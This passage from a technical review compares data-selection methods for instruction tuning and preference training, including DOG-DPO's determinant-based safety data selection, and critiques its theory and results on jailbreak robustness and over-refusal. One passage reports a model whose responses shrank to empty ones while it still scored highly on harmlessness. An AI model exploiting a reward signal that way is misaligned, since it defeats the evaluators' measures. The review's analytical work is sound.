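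When distance was measured with gradients, closer subsets consistently gave a lower loss on the queries. With two kinds of embeddings, the relation was weak or inconsistent. As in preference training, though, a lower loss did not always mean better performance. Among the closest subsets, those chosen with one of the embeddings had a much higher loss than those chosen with gradients, yet trained better models for four of the five tasks.

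### When variety helps

Pandia and colleagues also tested a simple diversity method that divides the pool into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then takes one random example from each. It did about as well as random selection on the three question-answering datasets. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture that covers many subjects and skills. The table compares OLMo 2 7B's scores after training on clustered and random subsets.

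| Share of pool | MMLU, clusters / random | BBH, clusters / random | HumanEval, clusters / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.6 / 60.9 | 48.6 / 47.4 | 30.5 / 30.8 |
| 5% | 62.6 / 61.2 | 48.8 / 48.8 | 31.8 / 36.5 |
| 10% | 62.7 / 61.6 | 49.6 / 48.5 | 34.9 / 31.1 |
| 15% | 62.1 / 61.9 | 48.9 / 49.6 | 39.6 / 36.4 |
| 25% | 62.6 / 61.7 | 48.4 / 48.2 | 40.2 / 37.5 |

Clustering scored higher than random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in three. It trailed by the most on HumanEval, a test of writing Python code, where it scored 31.8 against random selection's 36.5 with 5% of the pool. That result may be mostly noise, since random selection's score fell from 36.5 to 31.1 when the subset doubled in size. The gains on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, were smaller, at most 1.4 points, but clustering scored higher on MMLU at every subset size.

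Pandia and colleagues attribute these gains to better coverage of the pool, but a closer match to the pool's proportions probably didn't cause them, because random selection already matches those proportions on average. Taking one example from each cluster gives small clusters the same share as large ones, so the subset is more even than the pool. The effect is milder than in the spread-out ten, because k-means, their clustering method, tends to place more clusters where data are dense. The results on Tülu 3 are therefore better evidence for evening out an unbalanced pool than for copying its proportions.

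The budget matters as well. Nayak and colleagues selected between 500 and 10,000 examples and found that targeted selection often beat random selection at small budgets, but that random selection caught up on several tasks as the budget grew. They also prove an upper limit on how much the subset closest to the queries can improve on a random one of size B:

gain ≤ C · [ c·Δ·B^(−1/d) + Δ·√(log(1/δ)/(2B)) + W(pool, queries) + W(closest subset, queries) ].

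W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of examples would have to move to match another. Δ is the diameter of the pool, d is the number of dimensions, 1 − 2δ is the probability that the limit holds, and C and c are constants. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

The formula agrees with the direction of the results but does not explain how quickly they change with B. The gradients in these experiments have 8,192 dimensions, so the first term falls by less than 0.04% as B goes from 500 to 10,000. The third term does not depend on B. The limit therefore allows a large gain at any realistic budget, while the measured gap in loss on one of the tasks shrank clearly over this range.

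Some gains over random selection persist at large budgets. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), a method called RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size tested, up to millions of examples. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it scored 50.8, compared with 50.9 for the whole pool. But RDS+ selects data that resemble the target tasks, so it uses information about those tasks that random selection and diversity scores don't use. Random selection beat all but two of the other methods in that study.

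### Which guarantees predicted this pattern

Random samples are hard to beat because they already represent the pool well, and larger samples represent it better. For 10,000 random examples, the earlier Hoeffding limit on the error in the average loss is about 0.014, so another method has little room to match the pool more closely.

Diversity-based selection can help when a sample that mirrors the pool is not enough. If the pool is unbalanced, a developer may want more examples from a small group than random selection would usually provide. If the pool is redundant, much of a random sample will be near-copies. A small random sample may also miss a group entirely.

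Two of the earlier theorems fit this pattern. The bounds for sensitivity sampling predict a large advantage over uniform sampling when a few items can dominate the loss, as the refusal pairs can, and little advantage when all items matter about equally. The rate that Bardenet and colleagues proved for DPPs predicts almost no advantage in 1,000 dimensions. But none of these studies sampled from a DPP or computed sensitivities for a language model, so they do not test either prediction directly.

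The other guarantees did not predict whether diversity-based selection would beat random selection. The 63% ratio applies only to the score, and random subsets often reach it too. The k-center bound is too loose in high dimensions to rank methods, so it did not predict that k-center would do worse than random selection on Tiny ImageNet. CRAIG's convergence theorem requires a strongly convex loss. Optimal design assumes a linear reward and fresh labels, so its guarantee does not cover pruning a finished dataset for a deep network.

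### The worst-served class or group

All the comparisons so far use average scores, which can hide a failure on a small group. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured accuracy on the worst class after pruning image datasets. One method, which keeps images with uncertain predictions, was arguably the best on average for CIFAR-100 with one of the networks, but it removed some classes completely when it kept a tenth of the images. Vysogorets and colleagues found that every method they tested, including k-center, performed poorly on the worst class.

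They use a simple model to explain what would help. An easy class has values spread around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a hard class has values around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is a single threshold. With equal numbers from each class, the best threshold misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. Using two hard examples for every easy one would move the threshold so that both classes have a 9.1% error rate. This would raise the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1% but reduce the worst class's error from 12.1% to 9.1%.

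The examples within each class should be a random sample. Removing the examples nearest to each class's mean also discards more of the easy class, but it barely moves the threshold, whereas random pruning with the same class proportions does move it. DRoP follows this idea by training once on the full dataset, giving larger quotas to classes with more errors, and filling each quota at random. As Vysogorets and colleagues pruned more data, worst-class performance kept improving, though average accuracy was somewhat lower.

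Ordinary random selection does not protect small groups either. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds over land, fell substantially.

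A diversity method could help here only if rare groups stand out in its embedding, and often they do not. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested whether an example's distance from the centre of its class helps identify groups that go against the usual pattern. On a dataset of cars with misleading objects nearby, this score had an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for guessing. On a set of online comments, it did slightly worse than guessing, with 37.3% against 38.2%. The refusal pairs in the 100-pair example are easy to find because the example assumes they have zero similarity to every other group, but in a real pool they may look much like the rest.

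Scores based on a model's errors found such examples more reliably. Selecting difficult examples could produce subsets in which the misleading pattern was weaker, but models trained on those subsets did not reliably do better on the worst group. One reason, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), is that the usual coreset methods aim for high average accuracy. Dharmasiri and colleagues used random selection with equal numbers from each group as an upper bound for their comparison. This method requires a group label for each example but no diversity score.

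## How diversity-based selection performs on preference data

Most methods for choosing preference pairs rank them by reward or difficulty, and few select for variety. *AMPO* did so only among responses to the same prompt. The most direct test of a determinant-based score is DOG-DPO, a safety training method that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026. It selects whole preference pairs from an unbalanced mixture of datasets, where selecting for variety should have a good chance of helping.

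### From preference pairs to features

The pool contains about 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets. CValues supplies 130,575 of them, about half. Egida, a dataset for training models to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), supplies only 6,410.

DOG-DPO computes a list of features for each pair in four steps.

1. It runs both responses through the model that the developer is about to train and averages the last-layer representations over each response. The chosen average minus the rejected average is the difference vector z.
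2. In the largest dataset, it finds the 50 perpendicular directions along which the difference vectors vary most. These are the anchor directions.
3. It finds the main directions of every other dataset in the same way and removes whatever part lies within the anchor directions. What remains are that dataset's residual directions.
4. The pair's features are its squared coordinates along the anchor directions and along the residual directions of its own dataset.

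Most of the pairs with the largest anchor coordinates contrast a refusal with a compliant response. One anchor direction is about fraud, for example, and another about planning violent crimes. A residual direction in Egida picks out harmful requests disguised as Python code.

The residual features are also weighted by exp(−D²/2), where D is the pair's distance from its dataset's average, scaled by how much the dataset varies in each direction. The weight is meant to suppress outliers, but it suppresses typical pairs too. The average of D² equals the number of directions, so with ten residual directions, a pair with an average D² has a weight of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weight pushes most pairs' residual features toward zero. The selection therefore depends mainly on the anchor directions, although the residual directions were meant to protect what is specific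 to the smaller datasets.

### The kernel and the greedy rule

If φᵢ is the feature list of pair i and qᵢ is its length, the similarity matrix is

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ qⱼ exp(−‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖² / (2σ²)).

The quantity q, which Zhang and colleagues call the quality of a pair, measures how much the two responses differ rather than how good they are. Doubling z quadruples q and multiplies the diagonal entry Lᵢᵢ by 16. The exponential factor makes large subsets possible, because with inner products in its place, the determinant would be zero for any subset with more pairs than features.

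The greedy rule repeatedly adds the pair with the highest value of

θ·qᵢ + (1 − θ)·[increase in log det(L_S + εI)],

where θ is 0.1 and ε is a tiny constant. This version of the method is called DOG-D. A simpler version, DOG, ranks pairs by their total anchor and residual scores and does not use a determinant.

The log-determinant comes from D-optimal design, and Zhao and Jun question whether that criterion suits preference learning. The meaning of θ also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature and σ by ten would multiply the first term by ten but add the same constant to every candidate's log-determinant gain, so q would have more influence on the selection.

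Zhang and colleagues say the greedy search takes N·k² operations, which is about 2 × 10¹⁴ for selecting 30,000 pairs from 259,000, but they report about four seconds of CPU time. This is hard to explain unless the program split the pool into parts and searched each one separately, an option they mention. In that case, the program never used the determinant to compare pairs in different parts.

### What squaring removes

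Squaring removes the sign of the difference vector, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves the anchor features the same. The weight on the residual features can change, because the swapped pair may be farther from its dataset's average, but that weight is usually close to zero. If someone reversed every label in the pool, the averages would reverse too, and DOG-D would select the same pairs. Training on them would then teach the model to comply with dangerous requests.

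Squaring does stop pairs with reversed labels from looking novel, so selecting for diversity does not pick out labelling errors as it would with ordinary difference vectors. The anchor features would also work without labels, but Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on labelled data.

However, squared features can make pairs that teach different lessons look identical. The earlier pairs about nerve agents and soup had nearly opposite difference vectors, so their squared features would be nearly the same, even though the model should be trained on both.

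Perpendicular vectors can also have identical features. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have the features (1, 1). The method's features therefore cannot always distinguish nearly perpendicular difference vectors, even though Zhang and colleagues justify the method by arguing that such vectors carry complementary information.

### What Proposition 1 guarantees

The theory behind DOG-DPO consists mainly of Proposition 1, which relates the determinant of L_S to its eigenvalues. All three of its inequalities and limits are correct. The determinant is at most the average of q² raised to the power |S|, and it approaches zero as two selected pairs become identical. The most important part concerns the smallest eigenvalue:

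λ_min ≥ det(L_S) / λ_max^(|S| − 1).

Zhang and colleagues interpret λ_min as a measure of the worst-covered direction, so they take a higher determinant to mean better coverage. They also report that the log-determinant stays close to zero during selection, so the determinant is about 1. Suppose 30,000 selected pairs have a determinant of exactly 1 and a largest eigenvalue of 1.01. The lower bound on λ_min is then 1.01^(−29,999), or about 10^(−130). If the largest eigenvalue is 2, the bound is below 10^(−9,000). Both values are too close to zero to provide a useful guarantee of coverage.

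Even the exact value of λ_min would not measure coverage of the pool. L_S has one row for each selected pair, so a small λ_min means some selected pairs are nearly redundant. In the 100-pair example, if every q is 1, the determinant and smallest eigenvalue are both 1 for a subset with one tone pair and one code pair. The bound is exact here, but the subset contains no refusals. Adding a pair can never raise λ_min, so by this measure coverage could never improve as the subset grew.

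An appendix gives a similar bound for a different matrix, whose size is the number of features. With 100 features and the same two values, that bound is a far more informative 0.37. But DOG-D maximizes the determinant of L_S, and because of the exponential factor, L_S can have a large determinant without the other matrix having one. Even when the selected data covers a feature well, the model may still not learn the behaviour well.

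### Results on jailbreak attacks

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models with DPO on subsets of 10,000 and 30,000 pairs and attacked them with four sets of harmful prompts. They measured robustness as 1 minus the average success rate of the attacks.

| Training pairs | LLaMA3.2-3B, 10,000 | LLaMA3.2-3B, 30,000 | Gemma3-1B, 10,000 | Gemma3-1B, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
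| Random | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.679 | 0.692 |
| k-means clusters | 0.907 | 0.898 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Selected by a reward model | 0.856 | 0.960 | 0.675 | 0.717 |
| DOG (no determinant) | 0.908 | 0.961 | 0.727 | 0.769 |
| DOG-D | 0.956 | 0.966 | 0.765 | 0.773 |
| All 259,000 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.744 | 0.744 |

Attacks on LLaMA succeeded 3.4% of the time after training on 30,000 preference pairs selected by DOG-D, and 18.9% of the time after training on 30,000 random pairs. Diversity-based methods had a much smaller advantage over random selection on instruction data. DOG-D beat reward-model selection by only half a percentage point with 30,000 pairs, but by ten points with 10,000.

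On Gemma, several selected subsets produced more robust models than the full pool, so matching the full pool would again have been the wrong goal. Selective DPO, which removes difficult pairs, did best at 30,000 pairs, scoring 0.789. However, its score at 10,000 pairs matches the full pool's to four decimal places, and its truthfulness and toxicity scores are the same for Gemma and LLaMA. Some of these figures may be copying errors, so the comparison with the full pool on Gemma needs checking.

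A model can also resist attacks by refusing everything. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues used XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. On LLaMA, the over-refusal rate was 15.7% for DOG-D, 16.0% for random selection and 12.8% before training. On Gemma, it was 22.3% for DOG-D and 24.4% for random selection. DOG-D's gain over random selection therefore does not come from refusing more often. Their table gives lower rates on Gemma for DOG and DEITA than for DOG-D, although they state that DOG-D had the lowest rate of any DPO-trained Gemma model.

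Random selection was more competitive on a larger model, LLaMA3.1-8B, when training updated only a small set of added weights. DOG-D lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreaks, to 0.2%, compared with 6.5% for random selection. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 3.5% and 7.0% (7 and 14 of 200 prompts). On HarmBench, they were 0% and 0.5%, a difference of one prompt.

### What the determinant contributes

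The determinant seems to matter most when fewer pairs are selected. Adding it to DOG raised robustness by 4.8 points on LLaMA and 3.8 on Gemma with 10,000 pairs, but by less than a point on either model with 30,000. The comparison is imperfect because DOG also rescales its scores within each dataset and combines them differently.

Varying θ shows that simply choosing pairs with very different responses does not explain the gain. With θ = 1, the method ranks pairs only by q, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for θ = 0.1. The rates for AutoDAN were 21.4% and 2.9%. With θ = 0, the greedy rule uses only the determinant, which q still influences. The WildJailbreak result was then the same as for θ = 0.1, and the HarmBench results were somewhat worse.

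One possible explanation is that selecting by determinant avoids pairs of near-identical responses, which Razin and colleagues found can make a model refuse less. Such pairs tend to have short difference vectors and so tiny diagonal entries in L. Selecting by determinant also keeps the subset from filling up with copies of the same strong contrast.

The balance between datasets may explain much of the gain too. A random sample of 30,000 pairs contains about 15,000 from CValues but only 740 from Egida, the dataset that specifically targets jailbreaks. Choosing 6,000 pairs at random from each dataset, or all of them where there are fewer, would correct this imbalance without computing a determinant. Zhang and colleagues did not include this baseline. The strong result for k-means is consistent with a benefit from balancing the pool, but it does not show whether a pair's source or its content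 matters more.

All runs used one random seed. Replacing the anchor dataset with either of two others changed the attack success rates by at most 1.5 points, which roughly indicates how much small changes in the subset affect the results. But Laser, another selection method, scored 3.7 points lower on LLaMA with 30,000 pairs than with 10,000, so chance may account for several points. The 15-point lead over random selection is probably real, but the half-point lead over reward-model selection could easily be due to chance.

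Zhang and colleagues say they have validated the method only on mixtures of safety datasets, where the chosen and rejected responses usually differ sharply. They leave other kinds of preferences, more model families and larger models to future work.

### Active selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026), which appeared two months before DOG-DPO, reported that active selection had little or no benefit over random selection in online DPO. In this form of DPO, the model keeps generating new responses during training and a judge model labels selected pairs.

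The only selection method tested does not use diversity. It picks the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from how low a probability the model assigns to its own responses. From these prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest absolute gap in implicit reward. This second rule favours pairs whose winner the model already predicts with confidence. Labels on such pairs add little information about the reward, which may partly explain the weak results.

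The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B learned from judges that included weak, strong and safety-specific reward models and GPT-5-mini. Qwen2.5-7B learned from three sizes of GPT-5. Every combination ran with three random seeds. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of 27 combinations.

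| Task, model and judge | Random | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, strong reward model | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, safety reward model | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

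The win rates can be misleading. When Gemma-2B was trained with the safety reward model, its responses to 16 test prompts became shorter until all were empty by step 500, yet its win rate for harmlessness was still above 70%. To detect such failures, Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In this setting, accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average with random selection and did not fall with active selection. They suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile models. But when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions with the weak reward model, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose slightly with random selection, so the effect is not consistent.

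Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because a model's own responses already make good training pairs. This could also explain why DOG-DPO had more room to improve on random selection, since it selected from a fixed, unbalanced mixture. Neither study tests this explanation directly. Oh and colleagues list diversity-based methods among the alternatives they did not try, so their results do not contradict those for DOG-DPO.

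### Selecting by reward margin

Selecting pairs by reward margin has worked better on finished datasets than it did in online DPO. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) select pairs in which the chosen response clearly has the higher reward. They theorize that label errors shrink the learned reward toward zero, and that selecting pairs with large margins inflates it again.

Their method, BeeS, takes one margin from a reward model and another from the implicit reward of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. It converts each margin to a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is correct, then combines the two:

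P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

Two probabilities of 0.9 give a combined value of 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5. The method therefore ranks pairs low when the two sources disagree, and it keeps the pairs with the highest values.

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for two versions of Llama-3-8B trained on subsets of 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of each dataset. In Llama-UltraFeedback, a Llama model wrote the responses.

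| Model and dataset | Random 10% | BeeS 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 11.0% | 19.1% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.6% | 30.5% | 26.5% |
| Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 9.5% | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 31.9% | 36.5% | 32.4% |

BeeS beat random selection by 4.6 to 10.5 points and the full dataset by about four points each time. It stayed ahead in all four rows after controlling for length. Deng and colleagues also applied it to three rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round. This again did better than training on all pairs, but they didn't compare it with a random subset of 5,000, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of pairs mattered.

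Performance depends heavily on the sign of the margin. On UltraFeedback prompts, a smaller model trained on the 2,000 pairs with the largest implicit margins won 90% of comparisons on an easier version of AlpacaEval. The model won 37% when trained on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative margins, and 83% when trained on random pairs. These results conflict with the method of Qi and colleagues, which keeps the pairs with the smallest signed margins. The two studies compute the implicit reward with different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

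Like preference divergence, BeeS uses labels to remove doubtful pairs. The method Oh and colleagues tested chooses pairs before the judge labels them, so it cannot filter out labelling mistakes. This may be the main reason margins helped in one study and not in the other.

### Selecting by preference variance

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts instead of pairs. For each prompt, the model writes five responses, and a reward model gives the probability that each response is preferred to each of the others. Preference variance is the variance of these probabilities around one half. It is near zero if all five responses are about equally good, and it cannot exceed 0.25.

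Their first theorem says that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, computed from the model's current implicit rewards. As stated, this bound can't hold for labelled pairs, because every implicit reward is zero at the start of training. The variance would therefore be zero, which would force the gradient to be zero, and DPO could never begin.

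Another theorem replaces this variance with the one computed by the reward model and adds an error term. If the implicit reward and the reward model's score differ by one point on any response, the error term is at least 2, which is eight times the largest possible variance, so the bound hardly depends on which prompts the developer selects.

The method still makes sense, because a model can learn little from a prompt whose responses are all equally good. In experiments with two models and two datasets, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave length-controlled win rates 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.2 to 2.4 points.

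Guo and colleagues also trained a model on the high-variance tenth of UltraFeedback, with its original labels. It had a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for a model trained on the full dataset. They did not train on a random tenth, so this result shows that a small subset can be enough, but not that variance is a good way to choose it.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also studied UltraFeedback, in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored the existing responses to each prompt, separated the third of prompts whose responses varied most in score, and divided the rest by average score. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B after DPO and after SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

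| Training prompts | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Low variance, low average score | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Low variance, high average score | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| All | 18.2% | 17.5% |

The pattern did not hold for Mistral-7B with DPO, where all four subsets scored between 6.7% and 7.2%. Guo and colleagues measured variance among responses from the model they were training, while Lee and colleagues used responses from several other models. In Lee and colleagues' data, high variance may often mean that some responses are very poor.

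### The quality of the chosen responses

The advantage of prompts with high average scores is consistent with a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most in DPO. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then built training sets from different combinations of those responses. The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a Llama model trained on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three seeds.

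| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Third best | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth best | Worst | 25.8% |

Lowering the quality of the chosen response reduced performance by up to 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with the second-best response reduced it by 2.9. Changing the chosen response also changes the quality gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held nearly constant, while a larger gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were fixed.

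These experiments compare ways of constructing pairs, not subsets of a finished dataset, but they show a weakness of difference vectors. A pair with an excellent and a good response can have the same difference vector as a pair with a mediocre and a poor response. Selection based on a determinant of difference vectors would treat the two pairs as duplicates and could keep either, although the excellent response is probably much more useful for training.

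The choice of rejected response still matters to some extent. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and trained four models on 21 combinations of high- and low-reward responses. The best rejected response was usually about two standard deviations below the average reward, not the worst one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing this rejected response with one two standard deviations above the average gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the usual best-and-worst pair. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the average, the win rate fell to 34.6%. The best-and-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, another case in which a lower loss did not mean a better model.

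### Baselines, seeds and over-refusal

The studies differ in how well they control for chance and for unwanted refusals.

| Study | Random subset of equal size | Repeated seeds | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (DOG-DPO) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | Yes | Three | No, but general accuracy |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes, except for repeated rounds | Not in the main results | No |
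| Guo and colleagues | Yes for half of the prompts, no for a tenth | Not in the main results | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Not in the main results | No |
| Pan and colleagues | No, they constructed the pairs | Three | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | No, they constructed the pairs | Not in the main results | No |

Repeated seeds matter because the same method can give quite different results from run to run. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the median standard deviation of the win rate across seeds was 2.7 points, and in a few settings the standard deviation exceeded 30 points. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset may vary less, but gains of one to three points, like most of those for preference variance, are still too small to establish from a single run. The larger gains for BeeS and DOG-D over random selection are much harder to attribute to chance.
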